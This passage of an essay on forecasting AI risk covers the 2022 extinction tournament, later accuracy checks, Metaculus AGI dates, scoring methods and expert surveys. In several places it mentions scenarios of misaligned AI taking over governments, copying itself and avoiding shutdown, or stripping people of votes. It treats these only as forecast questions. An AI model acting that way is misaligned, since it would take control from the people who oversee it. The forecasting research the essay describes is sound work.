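Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The long-range forecasts

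| Median chance of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. For a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was several times higher.

For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters 9% and 1%. (These totals are easy to mistake for figures about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, quotes the 6% and 1% as AI forecasts in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.)

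The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, much lower than for AI. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast is only a rough guide, but it suggests they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

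None of these questions is about takeover, so the low numbers are not estimates of takeover risk. Many of the teams' arguments against extinction were about logistics. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and others argued that an AI would have no reason to hunt down remote tribes that posed no threat to it. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would kill everyone, but they have little bearing on whether it could take control of governments and industry. Other arguments do apply to takeover. Sceptics expected people to keep AI away from critical systems and to regulate it once it looked dangerous, while the more worried participants expected people to hand those systems over to AI for the large gains in efficiency.

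A much smaller exercise, with thirteen contributors, did cover takeover. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe happened before AI was advanced enough to attempt a takeover. The question is broader than extinction and the forecast is conditional, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.38%, or even with 2.13%. Still, the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The forecast also makes it harder to argue that skilled forecasters as a group think the risk is tiny.

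### Disagreement within each group

Half of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or less, and estimates within that half varied enormously. The highest estimate in the whole group was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Six superforecasters answered exactly zero, which may mean they thought it was impossible or that they rounded down.

The AI experts' answers were closer together but still varied widely, with all but two falling between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. For extinction by 2030, their largest answer was about ten billion times their smallest.

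Excluding zeros, the middle 90% of all participants' answers for 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. With answers this spread out, the method of averaging has a large effect. When the answers are converted into yearly risks, their ordinary mean is 0.12% and their geometric mean is 0.0055%, a 22-fold difference. The median lies between the two.

A reader could easily miss all this because the published intervals around the medians look narrow. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval is only about twice the lower end. That interval describes how much the median might have changed if the organisers had recruited a different set of similar people, not how unsure those people were or how much they disagreed. A large group could produce a very stable median even if its members' forecasts differed widely.

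Some of the extreme answers were probably careless. One participant recalled people who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who put the total number of future humans at under 100. The median is useful here because a few absurd answers barely move it.

### Why so few people changed their minds

The tournament's participants exchanged arguments for months, with money at stake, but Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report "minimal convergence of beliefs."

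Poor discussion may be part of the reason. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants wrote afterwards that feedback from teammates often took more than a week, that many notes looked hastily written, and that only about a third of one team joined the discussion. One superforecaster thought the effort was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would rather have focused on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also found that many colleagues saw recent progress in AI as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely.

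Karger doubts that better discussion would have made much difference. In the later study by Rosenberg and colleagues, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk and, in his view, came to understand each other's arguments well, but their views barely changed. He concedes that critics could always ask for more hours, but sees no sign that even a thousand would have produced agreement.

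The two groups may also have differed before the tournament. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Joining a long tournament about the end of the world is also more unusual for an academic than for a hobbyist forecaster, so the experts who stayed may have been especially open to unorthodox ideas. This weakens any claim that the 3% represents AI experts in general.

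But this kind of selection can't be the whole explanation. Effective altruists tend to think nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction. Toby Ord, whose estimates are well known among them, put the existential risk from it at 0.1% over a century. Yet the tournament's nuclear experts gave a median of 0.55% for extinction from nuclear war by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was similar. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give them for the others. Part of the disagreement over AI may therefore be about how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI would not settle.

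The organisers' background material may also have influenced the forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk: 5% four times, 10%, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. People asked for a number they have never thought about tend to stay near one they have just seen, a habit psychologists call anchoring. The experts' 3% is close enough to the listed figures to suggest anchoring. A participant who gave 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the highest respectable answer and hadn't wanted to exceed it. The institute also tested the question wording on members of the public, and their median estimate for extinction from any cause changed by a factor of around a million.

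Anchoring doesn't explain the gap between the groups very well, though. The superforecasters saw the same list and gave estimates far below most of those on it. If the list influenced everyone, it should have pulled the two groups together, and without it they might have been further apart. Anchoring is a better reason to distrust the level of the experts' median than to dismiss their disagreement with the superforecasters.

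### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (The total of 172 presumably includes each date and sub-question separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with what happened.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve.

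| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly forecast these four results better than the superforecasters did, but how much better depends on how many separate surprises there were. The results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. If they were independent, we could multiply each column, which gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is nearer to 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one row.

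On climate technology, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI could come from general optimism about technology as easily as from special insight into AI.

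Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Neither group's typical member beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Several questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and rules like these do well on such questions. They would also do well at forecasting takeover in every year before it happened. A good score on questions like these therefore shows very little about whether a forecaster would see a sharp break coming.

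The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the extended trend.

The reason for the gain also shows its limit. Suppose each of n forecasters makes an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

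σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero because individual mistakes cancel out, but the first term stays. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of even an infinite crowd would keep 30% of the variance of a single forecast. This formula is for the mean, but the median has the same weakness. Both groups expected too little from AI, and averaging doesn't remove an error that nearly everyone shares.

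A later set of forecasts was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, fairly close on two other tests, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On Cybench, some respondents seem to have ignored the existing trend, and others assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores. The respondents and questions differed from those in 2022, so the comparison is rough, but the results suggest that forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress.

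### Do the misses discredit the low estimates?

The forecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to a result that arrived within three years gave extinction a 0.38% chance. Their mistake on the first question is relevant to the second because whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time was one of the two central arguments in the teams' discussions of catastrophe. Sceptics cited past failures to predict AI as a reason for low numbers.

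The obvious defence is that solving olympiad problems is nothing like killing eight billion people, so the low estimates are untouched. That goes too far the other way. The superforecasters themselves thought progress mattered, since assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median for extinction from 0.225% to 1%. (The starting figure is lower than 0.38% because it covers only those who answered a survey after the tournament.)

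Their own answers allow a rough estimate of how far they ought to move. In the same survey they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. If p is the chance of AGI by 2070 and r is the risk of extinction if it doesn't arrive by then, the total risk is

p × 1% + (1 − p) × r.

With p at 13% and a total of 0.225%, r is about 0.11%. If superforecasters raised p to 80% because of the surprises of the last few years, and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 0.82%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians. A superforecaster who accepted having been badly wrong about the speed of progress should therefore have nearly quadrupled the estimate, which would still have been below the 2% that the AI experts gave in the same survey.

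To reach the experts' figures, the superforecasters would also have to change their minds about what happens after AGI arrives, and benchmark scores provide little evidence on that. An earlier arrival would leave more of the century for something to go wrong, which is a reason to raise their forecast somewhat above 1%, but they wouldn't have to change their views on human survival and regulation.

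Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk, which also counts against treating the low estimates as discredited. If low estimates came from poor forecasting, the least accurate participants should have given the lowest ones, and they didn't. The most accurate participants didn't give the lowest estimates either, so the correlation doesn't support the superforecasters' view. The public sample was the only group in which more accurate people tended to be less worried.

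This result is weaker than it looks, because the participants' short-range scores were so similar that luck may explain most of the differences between them. Noise in a measure reduces its correlation with anything else, multiplying it by the square root of the measure's reliability, the share of the variation that reflects real differences. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.13, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample of 169 people. So skill on short-range questions might still matter for long-range ones, and this test could have missed it.

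Early scoring also tends to expose the sceptics' mistakes first, because a forecast that AI will advance slowly can fail as soon as AI advances quickly, whereas a forecast that AGI will probably come by 2030 can't fail until 2030. One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91) if he doesn't.

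The two groups disagreed less about how to spend money than about their forecasts. When asked how to split an extra $10,000 between different threats to humanity, both gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters apparently thought that the risk was small but that too little money was going towards reducing it.

### Metaculus and the date of AGI

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022. On Metaculus, anyone can make or revise a forecast at any time, so the combined forecast can change with the news. Participants compete mainly for points and reputation, and the group changes as people join, leave or stop updating their forecasts.

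In its main question about AGI, Metaculus asks forecasters when developers will first announce a general AI system. In 2020, forecasters still expected this to be several decades away. Their median date was about 2031 at the end of 2024, shifted later to about 2033 during 2025, and was 2032 in the list that Growiec and Prettner published in April 2026.

Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their own probabilities will move, so movement in both directions is not a sign of confusion. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2032 a 50% chance today, but is sure she will say 60% next year, should say 60% now. The long shift towards earlier dates before 2025 is more worrying, since it may mean that the community had been too slow to respond to progress. The smaller shifts since then look more like ordinary reactions to news, although a change in who was forecasting could also have produced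 them.

To meet the question's criteria, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test with text, images and sound, in which expert judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also score highly on exam questions across many subjects, solve difficult programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a detailed model car from its instructions using a robot. An easier question on the site, about "weakly general" AI, replaces these with a simpler conversation test, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, a school mathematics exam and an old video game.

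None of these criteria measures whether a system could take power. An AI that ran a company's research better than any human and found security flaws in other people's computers would not qualify if it couldn't assemble the model car, while a system that met every criterion might be harmless. A delay in robotics could push back the Metaculus date without reducing the risk from software that acts through the internet and people.

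The wording of a question about AGI can matter more than any recent change in the forecast date. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave three forecasts that a headline could each describe as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. They gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. They gave 13% to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI able to replace human labour completely, or an equally profound transformation. They gave 3.75% to AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070.

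## Experiments on forecasts that cannot be checked in time

The 2022 tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's answers to distant questions. This is a form of intersubjective scoring, which compares a forecast with other people's forecasts because the true answer isn't available. It gives forecasters a reason to work hard on questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes, but it can reward them for making the same mistake.

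### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The tournament used reciprocal scoring, a method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Everyone answers the same question. The organiser then takes the median of each team's forecasts and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast was to the other team's median.

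Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers may have little reason to do research. Suppose three of them are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They would win the same prize if they all wrote zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after weeks of modelling. But if they all know that one of them will do the modelling whatever happens, the others can only match her by doing it too. The method therefore depends on forecasters trusting each other's ability. *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021), a column on Scott Alexander's blog, points out that if many weak forecasters take part, the strong ones will predict the weak answer and everyone will converge on it.

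A forecaster also has a reason to ignore information the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

An experiment in June 2021 tested the method on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The 1,284 participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by random draw. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and could win prizes for accuracy. In the table, lower error scores are better, and zero is the average for the random-prize group.

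| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, full range of estimates | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Prizes at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did about as well as those who tried to match reality on the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate. They did slightly worse on the measure that covered the full range of outcomes they thought possible. Both groups did better than the group given prizes at random.

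This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try, but weaker evidence about questions like takeover, because the superforecasters they had to match were trying to be accurate about events a few weeks away. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that people have a stronger reason to be truthful when predicting a more skilled group than when predicting a group of equals. On a question about 2100, everyone is predicting equals, and the outcome won't be known in time to correct their forecasts.

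### When both teams make the same mistake

Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions that nobody could ever settle. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters, all with excellent records, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. They were told to assume that each policy began immediately and that nothing else changed. Without these instructions, as in an ordinary conditional forecast, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still expect more deaths if there is a mask rule, because governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, someone might give a higher chance of takeover if governments sign a strict AI treaty, because alarming incidents would make a treaty more likely.

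The two teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But the median of their pooled forecasts of total deaths was too low in both years. It was 280,000 for 2020, when the United States reported nearly 379,000 deaths, and about 110,000 for 2021, when the country reported nearly 317,000 in the first nine months. The 2020 death toll was still within the range the forecasters thought reasonably likely. Agreement between teams is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since both can rely on the same news reports and epidemiological models.

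Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Let x be her own estimate, m the answer she expects from the others, α the weight she puts on the truth and π the weight she puts on the prize. Her best answer is

(αx + πm)/(α + π).

The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so a forecaster's own estimate is also her best guess of what the others will say, and she can report it. But people who forecast takeover often know that others disagree with them. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the other team's median to be 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize for matching that median as about the truth. Her best answer is (10% + 4 × 1%)/5, or 2.8%. If she is right and the others have all made the same error, the scoring gives her an incentive to hide most of what she knows.

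In the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%. The distortion was modest, but these forecasters had few fixed opinions to defend, unlike people who have argued about AI for years.

Comparing forecasts with a consensus is still a useful way to find skilled forecasters. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) divide the known signs of forecasting skill into five kinds and list them roughly by strength. Closeness to other people's forecasts comes second, behind a record of accuracy and ahead of behaviour on the platform, psychological tests and subject expertise. The comparison works only if the consensus is usually reasonable, and nobody knows whether it is for forecasts of takeover.

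### Predicting what a panel will say in 2030

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys in which AI specialists and others forecast AI progress. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every human software engineer. The institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

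The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Yarrow Bouchard, who raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), compares it to an election, where a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote could easily have a 90% chance of winning.

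The two quantities are related. Let r be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is then

s = ra + (1 − r)b.

A respondent's answer of 23% could reflect very different beliefs about AI, depending on what she thinks of the panel. The shares below are invented.

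| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

In the first row, the answer equals the probability because the panel is unanimous and always right. Bouchard's other example, a volcanic eruption, is close to that case, since nearly all volcanologists would agree on whether it had happened. The institute scored answers by their squared error, so the best answer for someone who gives an eruption a 51% chance is the average share of volcanologists who would report one, which is 51%. Bouchard thinks this person should answer 100%, which would be right if the question asked for the most likely share. The institute's approach would therefore work quite well for volcanoes, but it works badly for the general level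 of AI progress, which people will probably still be arguing about in 2030.

Respondents may not have worked this out. The description of the scenarios was several pages long, and at least one respondent later said he had misread the question. The published average could therefore mix predicted vote shares with ordinary probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

If the institute had simply asked how likely rapid progress was, it would have had no agreed way to score the answers in 2030. Using the panel's later judgement as the result let it reward accuracy. One of the report's authors defended this method by citing research on intersubjective scoring. Ezra Karger argued that it is also useful to ask a panellist who would call progress rapid whatever happened what the other panellists will say. He added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so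 an error in one question had little effect on them.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its online announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics were right about the number, but the institute did need a way to score the question. It could have asked for both the probability and the expected vote share. The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other complaint, that even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers. Someone who expected AI progress to stall would still have to choose that scenario, and setting the slowest option so high might raise everyone's expectations. The report's author replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

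A similar question about takeover would be even harder to interpret. If AI systems ran most of the economy in 2050 but people could still vote, a panel that agreed on every fact might split evenly over whether a takeover had happened.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find out why people disagree about AI. It asked sceptics and worried participants when AI would displace humans as part of an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to identify the source of their disagreement. The study took place in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results.

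The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

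| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

People quote figures from both rows, which can make it look as if there were two studies. The 20% and 0.12% in the report's abstract are the final figures.

The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% is weak evidence that discussion changes forecasters' minds. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Those three might have lowered their estimates without talking to sceptics.

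The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out an important omission. The sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made this same objection to Carlsmith.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed partly about what kind of evidence to trust. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter suggested that this group had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that an argument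 is probably not strong enough if it barely changes the minds of people chosen for their forecasting records. Both points seem fair, but they don't settle whether the argument the sceptics resisted was a strong one.

### Why so little evidence would bring them together

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their views, especially ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics had said that this finding would change their forecasts. If evaluators did not find these abilities, the concerned group would become less worried, because AI would have advanced for years without showing them.

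Even so, the researchers expected the answer to reduce the disagreement by only about 5%. They compared each sceptic with each concerned participant, and for the median pair the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. (This gap differs from the one between the groups' medians because it belongs to a particular pair.)

There is a mathematical reason to expect small reductions. Suppose a sceptic and a worried forecaster both give a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing.

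| | Now | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 4% | 0.25% |
| Worried forecaster | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24 | 41 | 19.75 |

The expected gap is 0.2 × 41 + 0.8 × 19.75, which is 24 again. Each person's possible future estimates must average to their present one, so if the two people agree on how likely the sign is, and the same person stays more worried either way, the expected gap can't change. A question can bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. The most useful cruxes are therefore often near-term events that one side expects and the other doesn't, but much of their disagreement is about what happens after 2030.

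The groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best cruxes were about AI alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often discuss them. Both groups would also learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted people would suggest that new information had appeared, though social pressure could also explain it.

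The researchers considered each question separately and didn't ask how strongly the warning signs were connected. Several related signs could appear together and change people's views much more than any one of them would.

### Measuring what a question is worth

A question that would do little to settle a disagreement can still be worth asking, because its answer could change one person's estimate a great deal. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change her estimate, given how far each answer would move it and how likely she thinks each answer is.

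The sceptic in the last table first estimates the risk at 1% and gives the warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If the sign appears, her estimate rises to 4%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.25%. Her figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%. On average, her estimate moves by 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 1.2 percentage points.

The institute reports the value of information as a percentage of the most that any answer could be worth, which is the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard measure from information theory gives results that match the institute's published examples. For a change from probability p to probability q, the information gained is

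D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The result is in bits. For a question with a probability c of being answered yes, the value of information is

V = c × D(risk if yes, p) + (1 − c) × D(risk if no, p).

In the sceptic's case, V = 0.2 × 0.0374 + 0.8 × 0.0059, or about 0.012 bits. An oracle's answer would be worth about 0.081 bits, so the warning sign is worth 15% of the maximum. A more dramatic sign can be worth less. A sign that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a one in a thousand chance of appearing is worth about 3% of the maximum, because she will almost certainly never see it.

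Most participants in the adversarial collaboration could find a question worth at least 5 to 10% of the maximum. In one of the institute's examples, a person whose estimate is 25% sees a 20% chance of news that would lower it to 6.2%. Without that news, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. A question about whether the news will arrive is worth about 5% of the maximum by the formula above.

### Growing questions on trees

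In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find questions with a high value of information. They asked each person to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They then asked for events that would change the estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events, with a branch for each outcome and a new risk estimate at the end of each branch.

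The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a similar record, estimated how likely the event in each question was and how it would change their view. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions.

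| Question | Source | Average share of an oracle's value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success in aligning AI far more capable than people | Platform | 0.28% |
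| Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

As expected, questions written to be informative about extinction did better than popular ones, but the size of the difference suggests that many people spend their time forecasting events that would hardly change anyone's view of the risk. The best question is less useful than it looks. It is about AI causing deaths on a large scale, which is a highly informative warning partly because it would already be a disaster. The question about money and votes is closer to takeover and would resolve early enough to leave time for a response. It would resolve "yes" if, for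 example, AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

With only eight forecasters, one unusual person can strongly affect an average. If seven thought a question was worth 0.5% of the maximum and the eighth thought it was worth 25%, the average would be about 3.6%. The forecasters also made many difficult judgements quickly, and were mostly sceptical about AI risk. Interviews suggested that questions about alignment mattered more to experts than to the superforecasters, but the study can't show whether expertise or worry about AI explains the difference.

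The method also assumes that people know how they would react to news. Someone who says a warning sign would quadruple her estimate may find reasons to dismiss the sign when it appears. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this assumption when questions begin to resolve in 2030.

RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away as a faster test. Organisers could then give more weight to the people who do well. The review cites an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in which his own predictions and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. Such tournaments would show who understands AI progress, but the near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament would make it hard to justify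 weighting forecasts of extinction in the same way without more evidence.

### Why markets can't simply answer the question

Prediction markets pay people for being right, but their prices would not show what traders think the risk of extinction is. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out by 2100 is worthless even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody could collect. The opposite contract pays $100 if humanity survives. Even a pessimist could treat it as a safe investment, because it pays in every world where the buyer is alive to spend the money. Scott Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, notes that the 2022 tournament partly avoided this problem by giving most of its prizes for things other than predicting extinction.

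Takeover differs slightly from extinction because people might survive it. A bet on takeover could pay out if money still had value and somebody could enforce the contract, but neither seems safe to assume.

Long waits also discourage betting. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that few people would leave money in a market for eighty years even to double it, because the return is only about 0.9% a year. The column suggests a chain of markets instead. Traders today would bet on the market's price in five years, traders then would bet on the price five years later, and so on until the last group bets on the actual result. This might work for questions such as whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. For extinction, the last market would still be unable to pay out, so earlier traders would be predicting other traders' opinions with nothing to tie those opinions to reality.

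Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish tried to avoid special bets altogether. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), named after the efficient-market hypothesis that prices reflect available information, they looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. Borrowers must therefore offer savers more in either case. A simplified version of the standard equation is

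r = ρ + γg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With ρ at 1%, g at 2%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 20%, the rate would be 21%. If growth stayed at 2% but extinction had a 10% chance each year, it would be 13%.

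Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below both figures. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or unsafe, within about thirty years. They thought anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates, or could borrow cheaply and spend the money now.

Critics doubt that enough people would act on their expectations about AI to move interest rates. Someone who bets on higher rates because she expects extinction benefits only if other traders come to agree with her while she still has time to spend the profit. Borrowing money to spend now avoids that problem, but lenders limit how much each person can borrow. Traders may also have given AI little thought, in which case low rates would reflect inattention rather than a considered forecast. And people who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates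 down.

Even a perfectly informed bond market would give little evidence about whether superforecasters or AI experts are right. Spread evenly over 78 years, their 0.38% and 3% chances of extinction come to yearly risks of about 0.005% and 0.039%. Moving from the superforecasters' forecast to the experts' would raise the interest rate in the equation by 0.034 percentage points, and bond yields often move by more than that in a day.

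## Surveys of AI researchers and other specialists

Only 29 AI experts answered the 2022 tournament's question about extinction from AI, too few to represent a field in which thousands of people publish every year. Surveys can reach many more specialists, but respondents spend minutes on the questions, while the tournament's participants had months.

The best-known series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The first two surveys drew on NeurIPS and ICML, and those from 2023 on drew on six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey. In October 2023 the team emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part and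 received 2,778 responses, or 15%.

### How many guesses become one date

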